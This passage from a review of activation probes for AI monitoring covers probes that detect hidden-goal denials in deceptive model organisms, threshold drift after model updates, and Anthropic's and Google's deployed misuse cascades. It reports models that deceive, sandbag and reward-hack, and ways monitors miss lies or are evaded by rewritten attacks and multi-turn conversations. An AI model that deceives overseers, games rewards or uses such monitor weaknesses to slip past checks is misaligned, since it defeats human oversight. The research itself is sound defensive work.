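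The result could mean that the label is wrong or that the probe fails, and no test so far can distinguish the two. The example may remind the organism of its goal, but it also puts evidence of the lie into the transcript, and the probe was trained on lies with such evidence. The team had also kept only denials in which the reasoning revealed the goal, with phrases like "I am indeed trained to underperform". Someone who accepts such reasoning as proof of belief for the other organisms needs a reason to reject it for this one.

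The Bird Labs organism provides better evidence that the probe responds to belief. Its goal is active only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 test questions for business customers, and in none of the 159 when one line of the prompt said the user was on the free plan. It denied having the goal in both cases. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users.

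An auditor who questions such a model as a free user would get low probe scores and might conclude that it has no hidden goal. The auditor would have to find a situation that activates the goal before the probe could detect anything.

### Why the two studies got different results

The headline figures are hard to compare because one is a balanced accuracy at a threshold set on everyday answers and the other is an AUROC for a single, unusually easy organism. It is fairer to compare AUROC on the seven organisms that both studies tested, so the last two rows of the table exclude the Bird Labs organism.

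| Probe | What it reads | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up probe of Cooney and colleagues | Answer to "did you lie" | 0.75 |
| Linear probe on one layer, trained on FIBS | The denial, with the reasoning before it | 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer |
| Axial probe, trained on FIBS | The denial, with the reasoning before it | 0.94 |
| Linear ensemble, trained on FIBS | Contrast score, without the reasoning | 0.89 |
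| Axial probe, trained on FIBS | Contrast score, without the reasoning | 0.90 |

When the probes read only the denial, the larger axial probe scores 0.08 to 0.20 higher than a linear probe. This advantage almost disappears with contrast scoring, probably because the added question gathers the relevant information at one token, where a weighted sum can use it. The axial probe can collect that information from several tokens without the added question. The linear ensemble also combines six layers, which may account for some of its improvement.

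The 0.94 also calls for caution because, in that comparison, the conversation still included the reasoning, which stated the goal that the organism then denied. The activations could therefore carry a visible contradiction, much like those in the training data. The figures from tests without the reasoning are a better guide to how the probes would do on a model that doesn't write down what it is hiding.

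Contrast scoring could also explain part of the gap between the linear ensemble and the follow-up probe. Both methods add a question, but Cooney and colleagues let the organism answer it and the follow-up probe scores a single "no", while the contrast score compares the activations for both possible answers. The training data also differ, since the follow-up probe was trained only on lies about which country a city is in. No published experiment changes one of these factors while keeping the other fixed.

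Earlier studies cited by Checkervarty report that new kinds of training data keep improving probes after more data of the same kind has stopped helping. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on the 28 families in FIBS by training 640 probes on different numbers of families, while keeping the total number of transcripts fixed. With about 6,000 transcripts, several families were often better than one. With 39,000, going from 14 to 28 families changed the AUROC by at most 0.005.

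Adding transcripts helped more consistently. Going from 39,000 to the full training set raised the AUROC for every kind of probe on each of the three models tested, though mostly by no more than 0.01. Both experiments measured performance on sabotage by agents, so the effect on hidden-goal denials could differ. The families may also be less varied than their number suggests, since 19 of them all add a question to an existing dataset. Other studies still provide good evidence for variety, but FIBS doesn't add much to it.

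The organisms probably explain a small part of the difference. Cooney and colleagues averaged over both Qwen models, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one, whose gender organisms acted on their supposed beliefs more often. If more of the denials in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test were therefore real lies, a good probe would score higher on it.

The two studies agree more than their abstracts suggest. Even with linear probes, better training data and scoring can raise the AUROC on these models from about 0.75 to about 0.90. At a 2% false-positive rate, the best-studied of the new probes still misses most lies on most of these models. An auditor could use this probe to choose which answers to investigate, but a low score is weak evidence that a model is not deceptive.

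Both studies also leave out the risk that training a model against a lie detector can teach it to evade the detector instead of making it honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025) warn of this risk in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that FIBS consists mostly of simple, artificial conversations, nearly all written by models other than the one being monitored. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed it with *SynthDeception*, a dataset for training new probes and testing the FIBS probes on models of different sizes. Its scenarios are more realistic and involve AI agents working in several fields, but it too is entirely synthetic. Models rarely deceive people unprompted in tests, so researchers still have very few examples of the lies they most want to detect.

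## What happens to a frozen threshold when the model or task changes

After companies build a probe to monitor a model, they fine-tune the model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or replace it with a new release. The probe's weights and threshold stay the same unless someone changes them, so the probe then reads activations from a model it wasn't trained on.

### Old probes on updated models

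In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested how well the probes still ranked texts when applied unchanged to updated versions of those models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

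Detection at a low false-positive rate (FPR) fell more noticeably than AUROC. For harmfulness probes, the median fall was 0.024 in AUROC and 10 percentage points in detection at a 1% FPR. For high-stakes probes, the median falls were 0.014 and about 12 percentage points.

The updated models usually still encoded the information, but in a somewhat different direction. Duan retrained probes on the new activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that directions rotated by 30° to 35° in distilled models, which learn from another model's output. The old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.011 on these models, so a probe can still work after a large rotation.

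Neither result tells an operator how many harmless texts will set off the alarm at the old threshold.

### A 1% threshold carried across 16 updates

To measure that rate, Shire and Kim trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate. Then they ran the same prompts through an updated version of the model without changing the probe or the threshold. They did this for 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated the test on a second dataset for two of the updates, which gave 18 results.

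In the first phase, the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine results. Most of the nine come from updates that turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. In the second phase, the FPR at least doubled in two of nine updates and fell by at least half in one. Eight of those nine updates start from a model that already had chat training. The table shows eight of the 18 results.

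| Phase | Update | FPR after the update, as a multiple of the FPR before | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| 1 | Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| 1 | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
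| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| 2 | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both chat | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, last step of chat training | 1.1 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| 2 | Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the worst case, Mistral's change from base to chat model, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 results. Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70, and none of these probes met either condition.

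Detection rose in all ten results where the FPR at least doubled, because harmful prompts scored higher too. Such an update would hurt users through more false alarms, but the monitor would miss fewer attacks. The update of Mistral's chat model instead lowered the FPR and cut detection from 74% to 37%. This failure is more dangerous because an operator who tracks only false alarms would think the monitor had improved. It happened in one of 18 cases, which is too few to say how common it is.

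An update can also leave the overall false positive rate (FPR) almost unchanged but raise it much more for some users. After the update from Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, two small Microsoft models, the FPR was 1.2 times its old value on ordinary harmless prompts and 2.2 times on the safe prompts in XSTest that merely sound dangerous.

The gap between the phases suggests that chat training causes most of the change in the rate. Consistent with this, the largest rise in the second phase came from its only update that starts from a base model, and the later training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, another open chat model, changed the rate by at most 22%. Shire and Kim also cite a concurrent study of two other model families, in which updates of chat models moved a 5% threshold less than updates of base models did.

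But the phases differ in other ways. In the first, Shire and Kim gave even the chat models raw text, without chat formatting. In the second, they used each chat model's own format and averaged the activations over the user's message only. They chose the second set of updates by a rule fixed before they had any scores, but no such rule survives for the first set. The FPR also tripled from the Llama 3 base model to the Llama 3.1 base model, with no chat training involved.

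Even the direction of the drift can depend on how the probe reads the text. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat more than doubled the FPR in the second phase when the probes used an average, but cut it by at least half in a variant where they used the last token of the formatted prompt. Shire and Kim also chose the layer again for this variant, so the change of token may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, an operator can't reliably predict the new rate from the kind of update.

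### How a shift and a wider spread multiply false alarms

An update can keep the order of the scores but move them all relative to the threshold. Shire and Kim describe this with a two-moment model, named after the two quantities it uses, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model moves each old score x to

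x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The modeled FPR is the share of moved scores at or above the old threshold. The shape of the distribution doesn't change, so the scores don't have to be normally distributed.

In this example, invented to keep the arithmetic simple, a model update changes all scores, harmful and harmless, in the same way. Before the update, the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless text, a mean of 2.5 for harmful text, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.326.

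| What the update does to every score | Mean and standard deviation of harmless scores | FPR at the old threshold | Detection at the old threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 and 1 | 1.0% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Adds 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 3.4% | 75% | 0.96 |
| Multiplies by 1.3 | 0 and 1.3 | 3.7% | 76% | 0.96 |
| Multiplies by 1.3, then adds 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.3 | 8.0% | 86% | 0.96 |
| Multiplies by 0.8, then subtracts 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.8 | 0.02% | 15% | 0.96 |

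In the fourth row, the threshold is (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.3 = 1.405 standard deviations above the new harmless mean, and 8.0% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The AUROC is the same in every row because adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number never changes which of two texts scores higher. The fourth row resembles most of the first-phase results, and the last row resembles the result for the update of Mistral's chat model.

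Moderate changes have such large effects because a 1% threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores, and many more harmless texts score just below it than above it. With a 5% target, the shift of 0.5 would raise the FPR to 12.6%, which is 2.5 times the target rather than the 3.4 times at a 1% target. In the real data, the FPR at least doubled in five of the 18 results at a 5% target, compared with ten at 1%. Even with a 5% target, Mistral's change from base to chat model multiplied the FPR by about 5, so the probe would flag roughly a quarter of harmless prompts.

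Shire and Kim committed to their predictions about the model before scoring the second phase. The modeled change in the FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, but most of these rates hardly changed, which made them easier to match. In the 22 combinations where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close in 17, while a version that used only the shift in the mean was close in 9, so the change in spread matters too. The model needs the scores from after the update, so it can explain a change in the FPR but can't forecast one.

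Why the scores move is less clear. In a smaller experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on either general instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. After 25 training steps, the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with the general data. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. If so, updates meant to make a model safer could especially disrupt its monitor. This explanation is tentative because they trained only one model on each dataset, and more training steps didn't increase the damage.

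### Re-setting the threshold on stored prompts

An operator can check whether an update has changed the false positive rate (FPR) by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting the alarms. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. Counting alarms detected 94% of the combinations in which the FPR had doubled or halved, while a check based on the AUROC detected 2%. Counting also correctly cleared 89% of the other combinations. Its mistakes probably occur because a 1% rate produces only about ten alarms among 1,000 prompts.

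To reset the threshold, the operator runs the stored prompts through the model once and takes the 99th percentile of the new scores, as in the original calibration. This requires no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts themselves, since their old scores can't be used for this. In the example with the scores multiplied by 1.3 and raised by 0.5, the new threshold would be 3.524, and the FPR and detection rate would return to their old values.

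On real models, a new threshold returned the FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase results, with detection ranging from 35% to 72%. On one dataset, detection fell from 40% to 35% after Mistral changed from a base to a chat model. The old threshold caught 79% after that change, but it also flagged 15% of harmless prompts. In most other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose. The nine results don't include the update that halved detection, so they don't show how much of that loss a new threshold would recover.

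*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a similar routine for security software, where the raw scores of malware-style detection models change with every retraining. At each release, the developer uses harmless samples to convert the new scores into false-positive rates, so a customer who blocks at 0.1% and sends an alert at 1% can keep the same settings. Harmless samples suit this purpose because they change more slowly than attackers' samples.

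Live traffic is a riskier basis for the new threshold than stored harmless prompts. An operator could set the threshold so that the alarm flags the same share of all traffic as it did before the update. This works as long as the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts accounted for most of the permitted alarms, which raised the threshold. The FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target in seven of the nine results, and detection fell to between 21% and 23%.

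Duan instead keeps the probe unchanged and fits a linear map from the new model's activations to the old model's, using the same unlabeled prompts run through both. In Duan's tests, the map recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70 for all 111 probes that needed repair. Such maps are less reliable for the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds, and the FPR remained more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all nine first-phase results with one kind and in six with the other. An operator who uses such a map still has to check the FPR and may have to re-set the threshold.

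### New tasks for the same model

A frozen threshold can also miss its target when the model stays the same. Gao audited monitors on four prediction tasks: whether a conversation is high-stakes, whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in its data (AgentDojo), and whether a browser agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench). Gao set each threshold on harmless cases, with the safety margin for 95% confidence, and applied it to separate test cases. Three of the monitors in the table use only a probe, and the other two combine a probe with a text-only classifier.

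| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | Harmless calibration cases | FPR and detection at a 5% target | FPR and detection at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Combined | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | Combined | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | Probe on the last token | 0.803 | 100 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo | Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.922 for single attempts | 100 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
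| ST-WebAgentBench | Probe | 0.874 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had decided that a useful monitor should detect at least 80% of cases at both targets, and no monitor did. The 80% minimum is a judgment, and the monitors fell short of it for different reasons.

For high-stakes conversations, the small calibration set forced a cautious threshold, and more harmless examples would probably have raised detection. For refusals, the calibration set was larger and the false positive rate came close to the 10% target, so the remaining misses are mostly due to overlapping scores. Some of the test requests also appear in the training data, but detection was nearly the same on the 762 that don't, at 71% and 77%. ST-WebAgentBench had too few harmless cases to set any threshold, so its results don't show how a working one would have performed.

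The AgentDojo probe missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Its threshold had to limit false alarms over ten attempts at each task, while its AUROC describes single attempts. When Gao recalibrated the text-only monitor for one attempt per case, its detection rate at the 5% false-alarm target rose from 5% to 36%, but the 36% comes from only 14 cases. The probe's detection rate of zero is also imprecise, since the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in which the agent obeyed before running the test, and considers the test too small for a firm conclusion.

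On AgentDojo, the calibration and test cases came from different user tasks. At a target FPR of 10%, the last-token probe had an FPR of 18.7% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 29.3%), and the text-only and combined monitors both had an FPR of 20%. Because the text-only monitor also exceeded the target, the change of tasks probably caused the extra false positives, rather than the use of activations.

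Activations did help in two of the other settings. At the 5% target, adding a probe to the text-only monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% on high-stakes conversations and from 61% to 72% on refusals, and the FPR stayed within the limit. On AgentDojo, the combined monitor caught the same cases as the text-only one at the 10% target. Both agent tests used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered one type of attack. Because its four settings differ so much, the audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

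In a larger test, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) also kept the models fixed and changed the harmless prompts. Linear probes whose thresholds were set to flag 5% of the instructions in the Dolly dataset flagged 12% to 26% of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts lowered that rate to about 5% or less, but on Llama 2 it also cut average jailbreak detection from 95% to 71%. The probes had reached 95% with a threshold that flagged far more harmless prompts than the intended 5%.

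For some new tasks, no threshold will make an old probe work well. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested probes on models that process both images and text. With a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on one benchmark, probes flagged as many as 79.5% of the harmless items on another. Resetting the threshold brought the FPR back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of harmful items, compared with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the new benchmark. The old probes no longer ranked harmful items above harmless ones. Harmless examples alone would not have revealed this, because the FPR looked correct after the reset. An operator also needs labeled harmful examples from the new task to decide whether to reset the threshold or train a new probe.

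## Probes in the services of AI companies

Anthropic and Google have both built probes for their own services and published results. Anthropic's probes flag help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, on newer models, with cyberattacks. Google's probes flag cyberattacks. Both companies use a language model as a second check on the probe, and Anthropic has also reported how often its alarm goes off on real traffic.

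### Anthropic's first tests of cheap monitors

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether probes could replace a separate classifier for prompts about biological weapons. They trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 by red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A probe that used a moving average performed better than a classifier that needed 2% of the monitored model's computation, but worse than one that needed 9%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt performed worse than the smallest classifier, which needed 0.6%.

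The moving-average probe was more useful as a filter. Placing it in front of the largest classifier cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Sometimes the pair did slightly better than that classifier alone, because the probe screened out more of the classifier's false alarms than of its correct ones.

The red-teamers had attacked other classifiers but never a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that a cascade could be easier to attack, because an attacker only has to get past the weak first stage.

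### A probe that scores the answer as it appears

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, also scores the model's answer while the model is still writing it. It combines activations from every layer of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed ordinary training in two ways.

The first is smoothing, which keeps a single odd token from having much effect. At each token, training uses the average of the last 16 readings. In use, the probe takes a moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number rather than 16.

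The second change is the weighted loss mentioned in the section on training. It gives most weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed readings:

L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ)

Here z̄ₜ is the smoothed reading at token t, y is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the cross-entropy for that reading and label. Suppose an exchange has smoothed readings of −3, −2 and 4. The third gets 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.03, compared with 1.73 if all positions counted equally, so training hardly penalizes the probe for giving the harmless opening low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 4.0 instead of 1.4. The heavier penalty makes sense because one high stretch is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

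To compare the probe with other classifiers, the team set the thresholds so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work had been kept out of the training data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller of two separate classifiers and slightly more than against the larger, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. This probably doesn't mean that the probe detected 98.6% of attacks, because an attack can also fail when the model gives no harmful answer. More attacks succeeded when the probe read fewer layers or was trained without the smoothing or the weighting.

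At the WildChat threshold, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a probe that flags 0.1% of general chat can flag a larger share of requests from chemists and biologists.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes. The team chose the weights for the average using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well, so this can't have inflated the result much.

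### From 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic

In the system that Anthropic built for production, the probe screens every exchange, and those above a first threshold go to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score combines both readings:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives a score of 4 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.85. The exchange would pass if the final threshold were 1, a value invented for this example. A high probe score can't block an exchange until the classifier has scored it too.

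Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this system on the traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment that scored real exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, 55,000 would reach the second stage and 500 would be refused. The probe's alarm rate was several times the 1% common in research, but the complete system's rate was only a twentieth of that 1%.

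In its announcement, Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts every flagged query, harmful or not. The false-positive rate (FPR) is therefore at most about 0.05%, and would be lower if some alarms were correct. For example, if one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system flagged all of the harmful ones, a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of its 2025 system, a drop of 87%. The other systems in the paper show that most of that drop has little to do with the probe. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability means an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

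| System | Computation, relative to the first | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

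A rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073% of traffic. A stricter threshold may explain much of the difference from the original's 0.38%, because the original was allowed to flag up to 5% of single WildChat prompts, while the rebuilt version's threshold was set to flag 0.1%. The 0.38% figure is also based on only about 19 extra refusals. The two-stage system without a probe refused slightly less traffic than the one with a probe, although they protected different models.

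The probe clearly reduced the computation needed. The final system uses about an eighth as much as the two-stage system without a probe, and about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Screening accounts for only part of the fortyfold reduction, because the newer Haiku classifier already needs only about a third as much computation as the exchange classifier.

The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests. Assuming that discoveries are independent, if the final system were no better than the two-stage system without a probe, red-teamers would still have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even if they found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the rebuilt 2025 design, the chance would be about 12%. No one found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours. But the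 paid red-teamers hadn't found one for the previous system either, and experts outside that program later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes on long prompts

Google's probes read only the user's prompt, which can be up to about a million tokens long. Averaging a probe's readings over such a prompt hides a short harmful request, and taking the highest reading produces false alarms (see the section on training). Kramár and colleagues tried several new designs to solve both problems without the expense of training on long prompts.

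One design, MultiMax, has several sets of learned weights. The probe takes each set's highest reading anywhere in the text and adds these readings together. It missed 0.4% of very long attacks but flagged 7.8% of very long harmless prompts. A version with twenty sets of weights flagged 82% of those harmless prompts. The design the team selected for further tests flags text less readily because it first averages readings over ten-token windows.

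The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed about half the gap in test error between an ordinary attention probe and the best possible one. Some of the apparent progress was luck, because certain random starting points happened to score well. Both designs the team took from the search resembled MultiMax.

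The table compares the selected probe with the later AlphaEvolve design and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same texts.

| Test set | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations with several turns | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
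| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Very long prompts | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did better than Flash on very long attacks and known jailbreaks, and raised fewer false alarms on security questions. It missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when the attacks were rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Pro or developed over several turns. Some of these differences are uncertain. For example, the rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations.

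Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other defenses because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The rewritten attacks are evidence that this isn't always true. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

The two-threshold cascade, in which Flash classifies only the uncertain cases, had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone when it used Flash on about 8% of inputs. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash alone. Past the best point, using Flash more often raised the error, so the probe must have classified some of those cases more accurately.

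The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the combinations is uncertain. The team also traced the cost curves by trying thresholds on the test data. This probably makes the best points look slightly better than they would on new data, though the team doesn't consider it a problem because they varied only one parameter.

Google's 8% and Anthropic's 5.5% aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is a share of real traffic, nearly all of it harmless. Google's is a share of test sets full of attacks and harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and such prompts are more likely to get uncertain scores. On ordinary Gemini traffic, the same two thresholds might send a much smaller share to Flash.

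The two cascades also handle very high probe scores differently. In Google's, such a score is enough to flag an input, so if the score is wrong, no later step corrects the false alarm. In Anthropic's, the classifier can override the probe, but it must run on every exchange that scores above the first threshold.

### A fixed rate against a weighted error in practice

Anthropic compared its classifiers at thresholds that gave each one a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, while Google chose each threshold to minimize a weighted error on validation data.

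When all classifiers are set to the same false-alarm rate on chosen texts, the one that misses fewer attacks is better on those tests. Google's method lets both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate vary. The AlphaEvolve probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 9.7% of short attacks, while the selected probe flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. With a lower threshold, the AlphaEvolve probe would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. The table shows each probe at only one threshold, so it is unclear whether the AlphaEvolve probe would then be better than the selected probe, worse or just as good.

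Google's method has the advantage of accounting for several kinds of harmless text. Its validation score includes ordinary prompts as well as attacks, and its test score adds security questions and long prompts, each with its own weight. Anthropic's comparison relies only on WildChat, so the probe's extra false alarms on scientific requests don't count against it. A company could avoid the drawbacks of both methods by fixing the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic and reporting the rate for each sensitive subject separately.

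Neither method guarantees the intended rate in use. Thresholds set for a rate of 0.1% on WildChat led to refusal rates between 0.036% and 0.073% on Anthropic's production traffic. Users were refused less often than intended, but the systems could have caught more attacks within a 0.1% limit. Google tested for this problem by choosing thresholds on harmless prompts unrelated to code and then measuring false alarms on coding prompts. The selected probe had a false alarm rate of 0.7% on the coding prompts.

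That 0.7% is for a single probe on a test set, without a second stage, and Kramár and colleagues report no refusal rate for live traffic. So although it is 14 times Anthropic's 0.05%, it doesn't show that Gemini refuses more often than Claude. The results also apply only to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to later models.

### Probes on the newest Claude models

Anthropic has since extended the cascade to cyber misuse. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, which are stricter for Fable 5 because it is open to everyone. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier, which decides together with the probe whether to block them.

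When a request sets off an alarm, most interfaces switch to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. A programmer whose harmless request sets off the alarm still gets help, though perhaps of lower quality. False alarms therefore do less harm, and Anthropic can set the threshold lower than it could if every alarm ended the conversation.

The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%) on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. The tasks are openly about hacking, so they should be easy to recognize. The alarm went off after 27 turns on average. The timing matters because the monitor is meant to interrupt harmful work before the model finishes it.

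By September, Anthropic was describing the first stage slightly differently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that passes on anything "cyber related", rather than anything suspicious. If this reflects a real change, the probe now detects a topic, like OpenAI's first stage, which only checks whether a text is about a sensitive subject. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had contrasted OpenAI's approach with their own first stage, which targeted jailbreaks. A topic filter sends more harmless work to the second stage, but to evade it an attacker has to hide the whole subject, not just the intent.

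Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. It expects Fable 5.1 to have clearly fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than the less capable Claude Opus 5. A missed attack is worse when the model could do more damage, so more false alarms are worth accepting. This reasoning is similar to that behind Google's weighted error.

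The card compares how often different models' safeguards block samples of security work. This is useful to people in that field, but the card's section on these safeguards gives no false-positive rate for all traffic. For the comparison on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic took the samples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. If those probes resemble the safeguard's probe, the samples will contain few requests that the safeguard's probe misses.

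Outside testers at Trajectory Labs also examined Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours. They sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from the model alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model with two levels of safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The two previous releases used the probe cascade, so Fable 5.2 probably does too.

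### Deception and cheating

All of these deployed probes are meant to detect dangerous uses of a model, and none is meant to detect deception. Anthropic studied the internals of Mythos 5 before its release and concluded that the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressions while it took them. However, that study investigated the model's behavior and did not involve raising alarms during customers' conversations. Some company may be running an unannounced deception probe, but the public evidence for such probes still comes from research.

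The closest commercial work concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, such as by exploiting a bug in the test. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, presents probes for detecting it in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). The company subtracted average activations on simple synthetic code examples to get a direction associated with cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection. It reports that the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the model's written reasoning, and that they work well beyond their training data.

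Goodfire tested three leading open models and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its definition is broad and includes copying a remembered solution after an instruction to solve the problem independently. If cheating is that common, the alarm threshold can be much lower than for weapons. If half of all runs involved cheating, and a probe caught 60% of those runs with a 10% false positive rate, 86% of its alarms would be correct. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 exchanges, a probe with the same detection and false positive rates would be correct in 0.06% of its alarms.

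Goodfire proposes using the alarms to pause training runs and to find tasks that can't be solved honestly, so that developers can fix those tasks. A false alarm then wastes some of an engineer's time. This is an easier setting than a public chatbot, so a probe that works well during training could still be unsuitable for judging whether a model has lied to a customer.

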